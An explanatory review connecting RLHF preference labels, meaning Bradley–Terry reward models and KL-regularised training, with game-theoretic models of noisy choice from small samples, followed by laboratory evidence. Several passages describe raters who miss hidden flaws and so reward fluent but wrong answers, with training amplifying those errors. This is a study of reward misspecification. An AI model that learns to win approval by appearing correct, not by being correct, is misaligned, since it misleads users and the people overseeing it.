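# Do small samples and noisy choice explain systematic distortion in human preference labels?

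## How human choices become a reward, and what counts as distortion

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, on people's choices between answers. A person, called a rater, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Developers use many of these labels to fit a second model, called a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

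A tired rater who clicks the wrong button is as likely to favour one answer as the other, so such errors average out over enough labels. Raters who cannot see a mistake in a fluent answer will repeatedly favour that answer, so collecting more labels does not remove the error. The statistical model behind most reward models accounts only for the first kind of error. Game theory has a richer model, the sampling logit equilibrium, in which people judge from a few observations, then choose with some randomness, and can err in a predictable direction as a result. Theorists developed it for large populations of players. Whether it also explains the one-sided errors in preference labels depends on what counts as such an error.

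### From one comparison to a trained model

After its first stage of training, a language model can do little except continue text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, points out that a model given a quiz question may produce another quiz question, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Developers next train the model on example answers, and then on human preferences.

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert asked two chatbots to write a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote rhyming couplets and the other wrote looser lines. No program can check which poem is right, so a rater has to choose. Some interfaces also have raters mark how much better their choice is. Raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale with no tie. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces these marks to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so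 a rater who found the couplets slightly better and one who found them far better produce the same label.

The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. To connect the numbers with the choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

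If the couplets score 1 point more than the looser poem, the predicted share of raters who choose them is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Conversely, the score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a 73 to 27 split, with odds of about 2.7, implies a gap of about 1 point. Adding five points to both poems doesn't change the predicted share, because it depends only on the gap.

Training adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible over $N$ labels, where $y^{+}$ is the chosen answer and $y^{-}$ the rejected one:

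$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{+})-r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big).$$

Suppose 100 raters compare the two poems and 73 choose the couplets. The average loss is 0.69 with a gap of 0, 0.58 with a gap of 1, and 0.86 with a gap of 3, because at that gap the 27 dissenting labels each add a large loss. The loss is lowest when the predicted share equals the observed share. A reward model that fits its data perfectly therefore reproduces the log-odds of the raters' choices, including the effects of anything that misled them.

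In real reward-modelling data, a given answer typically appears in a single comparison, rather than in a pair judged by 100 raters. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. The reward network scores both these answers and new ones that no rater has seen mostly from what it has learned from similar answers.

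The last step trains the language model. Developers look for a policy $\pi$ (a rule that gives each possible answer a probability) with a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the starting model. The solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) presents it as the common root of several training methods. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either goldfish poem and the score gap is 1. At $\lambda=1$, the trained model writes the couplets 73% of the time, which matches the raters'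 split. At $\lambda=0.25$, it writes them 98% of the time. With no penalty, it writes only the top-scoring answer. Training can thus turn a mild majority into near certainty, and it amplifies errors in the scores in the same way.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, so it has the same errors.

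### Human labels beside other rewards in 2026

Human choice is now one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and code, a program can check the result, and developers reward whatever passes. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes recent work that splits quality into explicit criteria and has an AI judge score each one. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces the human rater with a language model that applies written principles. AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback. Lambert puts a typical contract for human feedback at about $500,000 and says that much of the first batches is thrown away.

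The large developers still collect human labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers. Google's (2026) summary of Gemini's training data and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* both list human-preference data alongside reinforcement learning data. The proportions are hard to establish. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF and the process as opaque.

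*What Broke & Why* notes that the judge in preference training is more often a small network trained to predict human taste than a human. Developers can reuse such a network. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes its RLHF reward from an existing open reward model and collects no new labels. If raters' errors shaped a reward model, everyone who downloads it also gets those errors.

### Where the formula comes from

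The idea that choice is value plus noise goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published "A law of comparative judgment" in 1927. In Thurstone's model each item produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve centred on the item's value, and the person picks whichever impression is stronger. If the values are $v_A$ and $v_B$ and the spreads $s_A$ and $s_B$, then

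$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{v_A-v_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from the same story with a different noise curve, the Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the right. Let the rater's impression of each answer be its value plus an independent Gumbel error of scale $\eta$, the noise level, and write $\Delta=v_A-v_B$. The rater chooses A when B's error is smaller than A's error plus $\Delta$. A Gumbel error stays below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-t/\eta})$. Take that probability at $t=\varepsilon_A+\Delta$, average over all values of A's error $\varepsilon_A$, and substitute $u=e^{-\varepsilon_A/\eta}$:

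$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\int_0^\infty e^{-u\,(1+e^{-\Delta/\eta})}\,du=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\eta}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the score gap equal to $\Delta/\eta$. With more than two options, the same noise makes each option's probability proportional to $e^{v/\eta}$, which economists call logit choice. The person almost always picks the best option when $\eta$ is close to zero, and the choice becomes closer to uniformly random as $\eta$ grows. Many papers use the inverse, $\beta=1/\eta$, and call it the rationality parameter. Game theorists use the same rule in quantal response equilibrium, where players choose noisily but hold correct beliefs about how others choose.

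Whether the noise is Gumbel or Gaussian hardly matters. If both curves give 73% at a gap of 1, the Gumbel curve gives 88% and the Gaussian 89% at a gap of 2, and 95% and 97% at a gap of 3.

The source of the noise is less clear. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) attributes it to variation within a person, who may answer the same question differently the second time. Sun and colleagues instead assume that each rater has a fixed bias towards each answer, and that the randomness comes from which rater is drawn. When each pair gets only one label, the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

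The derivation depends on two assumptions that don't appear in the finished formula. One is correct perception, which means that the rater's errors on both answers have the same average. The average perceived gap then equals the true gap, the difference in value that the rater would assign after full inspection. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a fairly typical list of Bradley–Terry assumptions, which has transitive preferences, a single scale of value, dependence on score differences alone, and independence across pairs, but not correct perception. Yet an answer with a well-hidden mistake would violate this assumption, since nearly every rater would overvalue that answer.

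The other assumption is equal noise. Bradley–Terry uses one $\eta$ for all items, whereas Thurstone's formula gives each item its own spread. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) relaxes this assumption by giving each prompt its own noise scale, and shows that labels then identify only the gap divided by the noise. For example, annotators choose the better response 73% of the time whether the true gap and noise level are both 2 or both 1, and an ordinary reward model assigns a gap of 1 in either case.

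### Three grades of distortion

The benchmark is full-information logit choice, in which raters perceive the true gap $\Delta$ and choose A with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\eta)$, with one $\eta$ throughout. Actual labels differ from this benchmark because of sampling error and systematic distortion. Sampling error shrinks toward zero as the number of labels grows. An observed share of 73% has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points with 100 labels on a pair, and about 0.4 with 10,000. Systematic distortion remains however many labels anyone collects. It comes in three grades, for which the literature has no settled names.

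**Compression** pulls choice rates towards one half, but the majority still picks the better response. At noise level 1, a true gap of 2 should produce an 88% majority. If raters skim and split 62 to 38 instead, the reward model fits a gap of 0.5. When every gap shrinks by the same factor, the result is indistinguishable from a higher noise level and does little harm. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that DPO's one tuning parameter equals the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ divided by the raters' noise scale. A developer who knew the factor could therefore cancel it by adjusting $\lambda$.

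**Reordering** happens when compression is uneven. For example, three answers to one prompt might have true values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and A might be hard to judge, perhaps because raters skip the details that make it good. Raters compare A with C and B with C, but never A with B.

| Comparison | True gap | Share under full information | Actual share | Fitted gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
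| A over C | 2 | 88% | 62% | 0.5 |
| B over C | 1 | 73% | 73% | 1 |

Both majorities are right, but the fitted scores still put B above A, so checking each pair for a correct majority would not reveal the problem. The missing comparison is realistic, because answers rarely appear in more than one pair. Noise that varies only between prompts is safer, at least within a prompt, because it divides all of that prompt's score gaps by the same number.

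**Reversal** makes most raters choose the worse answer. If the true gap is 1 in A's favour but raters can't see B's flaw and perceive a gap of −0.5, only 38% choose A. Collecting more labels then gives a more precise estimate of the wrong ranking.

The grades of distortion affect the trained model differently. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only rank answers correctly, which they call order consistency, because picking the best of several candidates gives the same result under any order-preserving change of scores. Evenly compressed scores preserve the order, but they weaken training under a fixed penalty. At $\lambda=0.25$, halving a gap of 1 lowers the better poem's share from 98% to 88%. Reordering and reversal violate order consistency, and stronger training makes their effects worse.

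The argument for order consistency itself assumes that a rater's chance of agreeing with the true order is at least one half and rises with the true gap. If this holds for every pair, compression can occur but the other two grades cannot. The raters in the table violate this assumption because they do worse on the larger gap.

### Correct by whose standard

Calling an answer "worse" or a majority "right" requires a standard, and which standard applies depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and then a label is wrong if the designers would have chosen differently. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes and prefers. Or they may have authority as a representative group, a sort of "mini-legislature", whose verdict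 binds the developer because of who its members are.

Developers have used more than one of these. Coyne classifies OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT work under extension because the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cut-off for hiring raters. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work under evidence because its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter the workers by agreement.

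What counts as a reversal depends on the raters' role. If raters extend the designers' judgment, a careful rater who disagrees with the designers produces a wrong label. If raters hold authority, the majority sets the standard and cannot be wrong about it, but it can still misjudge the answers, as when a group approves code without noticing that it fails. Measuring the true gap by what the same rater would conclude after full inspection captures this kind of error under every role. This measure does not count a careful rater's disagreement with the designers as an error, and it also misses the mistakes of a rater who inspects everything but lacks the expertise to judge it. People with different values may also have different true gaps for the same pair.

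Unclear instructions may also lead raters to answer different questions, and their disagreement then looks like a high noise level in the data. InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, personal conviction or community standards.

Agreement among raters does not rule out distortion either. Coyne accepts agreement as a check when raters track the designers' view or an external fact, but not when they represent a varied population. Even on factual questions, raters can agree because they all miss the same flaw. Reversal is easiest to establish when something other than raters' opinion settles the matter, such as the correct dose of a medication or whether a program runs. To establish it for the tone of a goldfish poem, a researcher would have to show that the raters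 themselves change their minds when they look more closely.

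## Logit choice, small samples and their combination in game theory

Logit choice takes perceived values as given and does not explain how a person formed them. This matters in games because an action's value depends on what other people do, and a player rarely observes all of them. Some game theorists modeled players who choose noisily but have correct beliefs, while others modeled players who choose without noise but have only a few observations. The sampling logit equilibrium combines noisy choice with small samples.

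### A game for a large crowd

A population game has so many players that no single choice changes the totals, and everyone picks from the same $n$ actions. The state $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ gives the share of people on each action, and $F_i(x)$ is the payoff to action $i$ in that state. Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux (2015), in *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection*, use this framework for people who meet in random pairs. The framework also covers cases such as traffic, where payoffs can be nonlinear in the shares.

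Suppose the crowd chooses between two messaging apps, A and B, and people meet in pairs at random. Two users of A gain 2 each, two users of B gain 1 each, and a mismatched pair gains nothing. If a share $x$ of the crowd uses A, a user of A gains $2x$ on average and a user of B gains $1-x$. A's advantage is $3x-1$, so A is the better choice when more than a third of the crowd uses it.

In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by switching. The equilibria here are everyone using A, everyone using B, and exactly a third using A, where both apps give the same payoff.

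### Noisy choice with correct beliefs

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced quantal response equilibrium. Since everyone's beliefs are correct, the state must reproduce itself when people respond to it noisily. In the app game with logit choice, this means

$$x=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(3x-1)/\eta}}.$$

At a noise level of 0.25, the equation has three solutions, with 2.4%, 23.5% and 99.97% of people on A. When 2.4% use A, for example, B's payoff is 0.93 higher, and logit choice at that gap puts 2.4% of people on A. At a noise level of 0.5, the only solution has 98% on A. The crowd can't stay on B with this much noise, because enough people pick A by accident to make A worth choosing.

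McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium exists, and that with logit noise it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise disappears. They also fitted the model to data from several experiments. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) describe the model's main behavioural claim as people making "better responses" rather than best responses, meaning that the more a mistake would lower their payoff, the less often they make it.

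Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, objected that quantal response equilibrium in its general form can fit any behaviour in any game that a payoff table can describe. Goeree and colleagues accept the mathematics but reply that the result depends on peculiar errors. In their example, one action is worth 1 and the other 2. People perceive the value of the better action correctly, but they overrate the worse one by 2 with some probability and otherwise underrate it by enough to make the average error zero. If that probability is 90%, they must underrate it by 18 the rest of the time, and they choose the worse action 90% of the time. The usual assumption, that errors are independent and have the same distribution for every action, rules out such errors.

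The example shows that misperceptions can average zero for every option and still lead most people to the wrong choice if the errors are lopsided. Sampling can produce lopsided errors without leaving the modeller free to choose their distribution, which was the worry of Haile and colleagues, because the payoffs and the sample size determine that distribution.

### Exact choice from a few observations

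A newcomer to a town might try each route to work once and then keep to whichever was fastest. *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) defines an equilibrium for players who choose this way. In equilibrium, the share of players taking each action equals the probability that the action looks best to a newcomer who has tried each one once.

In one of their games, action $a$ earns 2 against $a$ and 4 against $b$, while action $b$ earns 3 against $a$ and 1 against $b$. At the mixed Nash equilibrium, 75% of people play $a$. If a share $p$ plays $a$, a newcomer who tries each action once earns more from $a$ in two cases. Either the trial of $a$ meets a $b$ player, which has probability $1-p$, or the trial of $a$ meets an $a$ player and the trial of $b$ meets a $b$ player, which has probability $p(1-p)$. If newcomers choose the action that earned more, the share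 playing $a$ stays constant when these probabilities sum to $p$, which happens at about 62%.

Separate trials can even lead people to choose actions that are always inferior. In another of their games, two people each own two books that the other would enjoy more, and giving a book away never benefits the giver. Yet in one equilibrium, 48% of people give at least one book away. Giving seems better to some newcomers because they met a generous partner when they tried it and a stingy one when they did not.

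Osborne and Rubinstein (2003), in *Sampling Equilibrium, with an Application to Strategic Voting*, changed what people sample. Each person now observes what $k$ others do, assumes the whole population acts in the same proportions, and picks the best action against it. In a sampling equilibrium, these responses reproduce the distribution that people sampled from. Each person judges all actions against a single sample, so an action that is worse than another in every state never looks best.

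They apply the model to an election with a left, a centre and a right candidate, in which each voter asks two others how they will vote. A supporter of the left who hears one "centre" and one "right" concludes that the left cannot win and votes for the centre. If the left and right have equally many supporters, the centre candidate can win even when just over a seventh of voters truly prefer that candidate.

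In the app game, suppose each person asks two others and then chooses without noise. One A user in the sample makes the perceived share one half, which is above the one-third threshold, so the person chooses A. The chance of finding at least one A user is $1-(1-x)^2$, which exceeds A's actual share $x$ whenever $x$ is strictly between 0 and 1, so A spreads from any positive share to everyone. With samples of four, one A user makes the perceived share only a quarter, so a person must find at least two to choose A. A then spreads only if its share starts above 23%.

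Oyama and colleagues studied these dynamics in general. They found that when everyone samples $k$ others, an action takes over from almost any starting point if it is the best response whenever at least a share $1/k$ of people play it. The result still holds with some variation in sample size. In one of their examples, with $k=4$, it is enough that 37% of people sample exactly four others, whatever the rest do.

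Variation in sample size can also have the opposite effect and keep a mixed population stable. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2025) shows that a mixed population is never stable in a two-action coordination game if everyone has the same sample size and that size is above one. It can be stable when some people have small samples and others have large ones. In the app game, if 55% of people ask two others and 45% know the shares exactly, the population settles with 18% on A. At that share, the informed people all choose B, and a third of the samplers choose A because they met someone who uses it.

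### Noisy choice from a small sample

The sampling logit equilibrium keeps the sample and adds the noise. A person observes $k$ others, counts how many chose each action, and works out what every action would earn if the whole population looked like the sample. The person then makes a logit choice between those inferred payoffs. If $z=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ are the counts, the share of people who choose action $i$ is

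$$L_i(x)=\sum_{z}\frac{k!}{z_1!\cdots z_n!}\,x_1^{z_1}\cdots x_n^{z_n}\;\frac{e^{F_i(z/k)/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{F_j(z/k)/\eta}}.$$

The first part is the multinomial probability of drawing that sample, and the fraction is the logit probability that someone who drew it chooses action $i$. $L_i$ is therefore the average of these logit probabilities over all possible samples. An equilibrium is a state with $x_i=L_i(x)$ for every action $i$. At least one always exists, because $L$ maps the set of states continuously into itself.

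Take the app game with half the crowd on each app and a noise level of 0.5. App A earns 1 and B earns 0.5, so a fully informed person chooses A with probability $\sigma(0.5/0.5)$, or 73%. A person who asks two others faces these possibilities:

| A users in the sample | Chance of this sample | Perceived gap in A's favour | Chance of choosing A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | −1 | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 73% |
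| 2 | 25% | 2 | 98% |

The average is 64%. A loses nine percentage points even though nobody has biased information. The perceived gap averages 0.5, which equals the true gap.

Both older models are limits of the formula. As $k$ grows, the sample shares converge to the true ones, $L_i$ becomes ordinary logit choice, and the equilibrium becomes a quantal response equilibrium. As $\eta$ falls to zero with $k$ fixed, people choose a best response to their sample, and the result is a sampling equilibrium in which they split ties evenly.

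### The variance premium

The loss of nine points comes from the shape of the exponential function. In logit choice, an action competes with the weight $e^{F/\eta}$. Suppose sampling makes a person overrate the action by $\zeta$ half the time and underrate it by $\zeta$ the other half. Overrating multiplies the weight by $e^{\zeta/\eta}$ and underrating multiplies it by $e^{-\zeta/\eta}$. The average of the two is above 1, because the exponential curves upward:

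$$\tfrac12\left(e^{\zeta/\eta}+e^{-\zeta/\eta}\right)\approx 1+\frac{\zeta^2}{2\eta^2}.$$

With an error of 0.25 and a noise level of 0.5, the action's weight rises by about 13% on average, even though its perceived payoff is right on average. This gain, the variance premium, grows with the variance of the error and falls with the square of the noise level, so it is larger for people who respond more sharply to payoffs.

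Logit choice depends on relative payoffs, so an error that raises every action equally has no effect. The premium for action $i$ therefore uses the error in its payoff minus the average error, where each action's error counts in proportion to its logit probability $P_j$:

$$v_i=\frac{1}{2\eta^2}\operatorname{Var}\Big[\zeta_i-\sum_j P_j\zeta_j\Big].$$

An action's choice probability shifts according to its net premium $\hat v_i=v_i-\sum_j P_jv_j$, the amount by which its premium exceeds the average. For linear payoffs and large samples, $L_i\approx(1+\hat v_i)P_i$.

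The number of options affects whether random errors about an option's value make people choose it more often on average. Suppose three options have equal value, and people perceive two of them exactly but overestimate or underestimate the third by one noise level with equal probability. They choose the third option 58% of the time when they overestimate it and 16% when they underestimate it. The average is 36.6%, compared with 33.3% with full information. With only two equal options, the same errors give 73% and 27%, which average exactly 50%. Overestimating one of two options has the same effect as underestimating the other by the same amount, so neither gains from being the uncertain one.

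For two actions with linear payoffs, the formula becomes

$$L_1\approx P_1+\frac{1}{2k\eta^2}\,P_1P_2\,(1-2P_1)\,\lambda^2x_1x_2,$$

where $\lambda$ is how fast the payoff gap changes as people switch from action 2 to action 1. In the app game it is 3. The correction is negative when $P_1$ is above one half and positive when it is below, so sampling always moves choices towards the worse action. Logit noise already makes people choose it some of the time, and sampling error makes them choose it more often still. The majority does not change sides as long as the correction is small. Applied to preference labels, this effect is compression.

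When the true gap between two actions equals one noise level, logit choice gives the better action a 73% share. Overestimating the gap by one noise level raises that share to 88%, and underestimating it by the same amount lowers it to 50%. The loss is larger than the gain because the S-shaped logit curve flattens as the gap grows.

With half the crowd on each app and $\eta=0.5$, averaging over every possible sample gives the exact share of people who choose A, which can be set beside the approximation:

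| Sample size $k$ | Exact share choosing A | Share from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.1% | 32.2% |
| 2 | 64.1% | 52.7% |
| 5 | 67.7% | 64.9% |
| 20 | 71.3% | 71.1% |
| Unlimited | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The formula works very well with 20 observations and poorly with two. With one observation, it predicts that a majority will choose the worse app, which does not happen.

Yet small samples can produce a false majority in other states, because the formula leaves out the shape of the sampling errors. When 35% of the crowd uses app A, A is slightly better, by 0.05, and 52.5% of fully informed people choose it. A person who asks only one other person has a 65% chance of meeting a B user, and then B looks better by a full point. Averaged over the two possible answers, 58% of people choose B. The errors still average zero, but they are lopsided, as in the example from Goeree and colleagues.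 B looks too good most of the time, and A looks far too good the rest of the time. If each person asks two others instead, 50.3% choose A, which is close to the fully informed share.

### The curvature premium

Everything so far assumed payoffs that change in a straight line with the shares. When they do not, sampling also biases the average perceived payoff. Suppose an action's payoff is $f(x)$, where $x$ is the share of people on it, and a person plugs in the sample share $w$ instead. The sample share is right on average and has variance $x(1-x)/k$. A second-order expansion gives

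$$\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\approx f(x)+\frac{f''(x)}{2}\cdot\frac{x(1-x)}{k}.$$

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a curved function differs from the function of the average. This difference, called the curvature premium, makes payoffs that curve upward look too good and payoffs that curve downward look too bad.

Suppose drivers choose between two roads. The delay on the first equals the share of drivers who use it, and the delay on the second is twice the square of its share. With half the drivers on each road, both delays are 0.5. A driver who estimates the shares by observing five others perceives an average delay of 0.6 on the second road, because squaring a noisy share raises its average. The average perceived delay on the first road is still 0.5. At a noise level of 0.5, drivers choose the first road 52% of the time, although the roads are equally fast. The variance premium cannot explain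 this, because it is zero when two options are tied.

In payoff units, the variance premium scales as $1/(k\eta)$ and the curvature premium as $1/k$. The curvature premium is therefore usually smaller when choice is sharp, by a factor of about ten at $\eta=0.1$.

The curvature premium also depends on how people turn a sample into a payoff. The drivers in the example first estimate the share and then compute the delay from it. If they corrected the squared share for sample size, they could estimate the delay without bias, and the premium would disappear. Linear payoffs avoid this issue because the inferred payoff is the average of what the action would have earned against each person in the sample.

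### The virtual game

Both premiums can be folded into the payoffs. Let $\hat q_i$ be the net curvature premium, divided by $\eta$ so that it is on the same scale as $\hat v_i$. When the sample is large, people who sample behave like fully informed logit choosers in a different game, the virtual game, with payoffs

$$\tilde F_i(x)=F_i(x)+\eta\log\big(1+\hat v_i(x)+\hat q_i(x)\big).$$

In the app game with half the crowd on each app, $\eta=0.5$ and samples of 20, the extra term lowers A's payoff by about 0.01 and raises B's by about 0.04, so the gap between them falls from 0.50 to 0.45. An observer who assumed full information and logit noise would infer the virtual gap of 0.45 from people's choices.

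An exact version of the virtual payoff, valid for any sample size, adds $\eta\log(L_i/P_i)$ to the true payoff, whatever makes $L_i$ differ from $P_i$. With samples of two, the inferred gap in the same state is 0.29. The exact version describes the distortion but doesn't explain it, because it doesn't separate variance from curvature.

### How large a sample the formulas need

Whether a sample counts as large depends on how sharply people respond to payoffs. Errors in the sampled shares are of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, and the noise level $\eta$ is the size of payoff difference that people can reliably distinguish under logit choice. The formulas are accurate when $1/\sqrt{k}$ is much smaller than $\eta$, which requires a large $k\eta^2$. This means samples in the hundreds when $\eta = 0.1$, but a few observations may already be informative when $\eta = 1$.

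The requirement suits people in unfamiliar settings, who may see little and choose noisily, and people in familiar settings, who may choose sharply but have long experience. It excludes people who see little and respond sharply to what they see.

The distortion is modest where the formulas hold. With full information and $\eta=0.1$ in the app game, the unstable equilibrium that separates the two conventions has 30.6% of people on A. Sampling 400 people lowers that share by less than half a percentage point.

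A different description applies when the two kinds of noise are comparable. Let $k$ grow while $\eta$ falls in step, so that $\sqrt{k}\,\eta$ settles at a constant $\tau$. Sampling error then becomes Gaussian, by the central limit theorem, and remains as important as the choice noise. Close to the state where the apps pay the same,

$$P(\text{choose A})\approx\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{3x-1+Z}{\eta}\right)\right],\qquad Z\sim N\!\left(0,\frac{2}{k}\right).$$

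With 100 observations and a noise level of 0.1, $Z$ has a standard deviation of 0.14, so neither source of noise is negligible. Each person in effect compares payoffs after adding a Gaussian error from the sample, as in Thurstone's model, and a Gumbel error from the choice, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Choice follows Thurstone's bell curve when $\tau$ is small, because the Gaussian error dominates, and is logit with a small variance premium when $\tau$ is large.

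Game theorists have derived this limit only for linear payoffs and only near an equilibrium in which people use every action, so it does not describe a crowd that is almost entirely on one app. The model also treats $k$ and $\eta$ as fixed and equal for everyone, but people may take larger samples when the stakes are higher.

### What happens with very few observations

If everyone observes a single person, any population game has exactly one sampling logit equilibrium, and the population reaches it from every starting point. The same is true if everyone observes two people and there are only two actions. Several equilibria can coexist if samples are larger than two, or if samples are of size two and there are three or more actions.

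A two-action coordination game has a unique equilibrium at every noise level only if seeing one person in a sample choose the risk-dominant action makes that action at least as attractive as the other. The risk-dominant action is the one with the higher payoff when the crowd splits evenly, and the unique equilibrium approaches everyone choosing it as the noise disappears. In the app game, this action is A, and the condition holds for samples of up to three people. At a noise level of 0.25, fully informed people can remain in an equilibrium where 2.4% use A. If they each see three others instead, the only equilibrium has more than 99.9% using A. With samples of four or more, the equilibrium in which most people use B returns when the noise is low enough.

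Less information can thus help a crowd leave a worse convention, because a few misleading samples can start the switch. This happens only when people's payoffs depend on what others choose, as they would for raters who earn a bonus for agreeing with one another. For people who judge alone, only the choice rule $L$ matters.

### When popular options supply more evidence

In the models above, a person evaluates every option from a sample of fixed size. But someone who reads hotel reviews will find many for the popular hotel and few for the other. *A Representative-Sampling Model of Stochastic Choice* (Danenberg and Spiegler, 2025) accounts for this difference. In a two-hotel example, hotel B is better than hotel A by $t$ standard deviations of a single guest's experience. A share $q$ of guests choose B, so a reader of $n$ reviews sees $nq$ about B and $n(1-q)$ about A. The reader picks the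 hotel with the higher average, without allowing for the number of reviews behind it.

The average for B has variance $1/(nq)$ and the average for A has variance $1/(n(1-q))$. Their difference therefore has variance $1/(nq(1-q))$, and in equilibrium

$$q=\Phi\!\left(t\sqrt{nq(1-q)}\right).$$

If hotel B is better than hotel A by one standard deviation and each reader sees 30 reviews, split evenly between the hotels, 99.7% of readers choose B. When the reviews are split in proportion to the hotels' popularity, only 92.5% do. A typical reader then sees about 28 reviews of B and two of A, and two unusually good stays are enough to make A look better.

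More reviews help surprisingly little. At $n=400$, about 1.3% of readers still choose A, the worse hotel, whereas almost none would with 200 reviews of each hotel. A's share cannot fall as fast as $1/n$, because the number of reviews about A would then stop growing, its average would stay noisy, and a fixed fraction of readers would keep choosing it. Danenberg and Spiegler prove that for any positive $c$, however small, the share choosing B is below $\Phi(\tfrac12 n^{c})$ once $n$ is large enough. With equal numbers of reviews, that share would be $\Phi(\tfrac12 n^{1/2})$.

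In this model, a majority of guests always choose the better hotel, because each review is right on average and the error in the comparison is symmetric. Suppose guests differ in how much they care about the quality gap and each reads reviews only from similar guests. Those who care most then see very few reviews of A. Danenberg and Spiegler show that when $t\sqrt{n}$ is below 2 for everyone, dividing guests into finer groups raises the overall share who choose the worse hotel, even though the information is better targeted.

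The problem can persist even when readers allow for sample size. In a variant with Bayesian readers, their estimate of a hotel with few reviews stays close to their prior expectation. If both hotels are better than that expectation, the less popular one looks worse than it is, so it stays unpopular and attracts few new reviews. In one numerical example, two identical hotels end up with shares of 11% and 89%.

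## Experiments on whether people act on small samples

People may pick the worse option because their choice is noisy or because a small sample misled them. Economists have tried to tell these two causes apart in laboratory games, where the experimenter sets the payoffs and records every choice. Choices in these games usually fit both explanations about equally well. An experiment that also asked people what they believed gives clearer evidence.

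### Twelve games played for 200 rounds

For *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, Selten and Chmura (2008) ran twelve games with 864 students at the University of Bonn. In each game, a row player chooses up or down and a column player chooses left or right. The students played in 108 groups of eight, with four as row players and four as column players. They played 200 rounds, each against a random opponent from their group, and saw the opponent's choice after every round. Six of the games were constant-sum, so one player's gain was the other's loss. Twelve groups played each constant-sum game, and six groups played each of the other games.

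In the first game, up earns the row player 1 point more than down if the column player goes left, and 10 points less if the column player goes right. The column player has the opposite interests, so left earns 1 point more than right against down and 10 points less against up. Up is therefore worth choosing only if more than 10 in 11 column players go left. A row player who judges from seven observations will choose up only if all seven show left, and a column player will choose left only if all seven show down. If $p$ is the share choosing up and $q$ the share choosing left, sampling equilibrium requires

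$$p=q^7,\qquad q=(1-p)^7,$$

which gives 5.7% up and 66.4% left. Nash equilibrium predicts 9.1% and 90.9%. The students chose up 7.9% of the time and left 69.0% of the time.

Selten and Chmura compared five models in this way: Nash equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium with logit choice, sampling equilibrium, Osborne and Rubinstein's equilibrium with separate trials of each action, and Selten's impulse balance equilibrium. In the last, players drift towards whichever action would have paid more in the previous round, with losses counting double, and equilibrium is where the pulls in each direction cancel out.

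The measure of fit was the squared distance between the predicted and observed shares for each group, averaged within each game and then across the twelve games. Some of this distance is unavoidable because a model makes one prediction per game, and groups that play the same game differ from one another.

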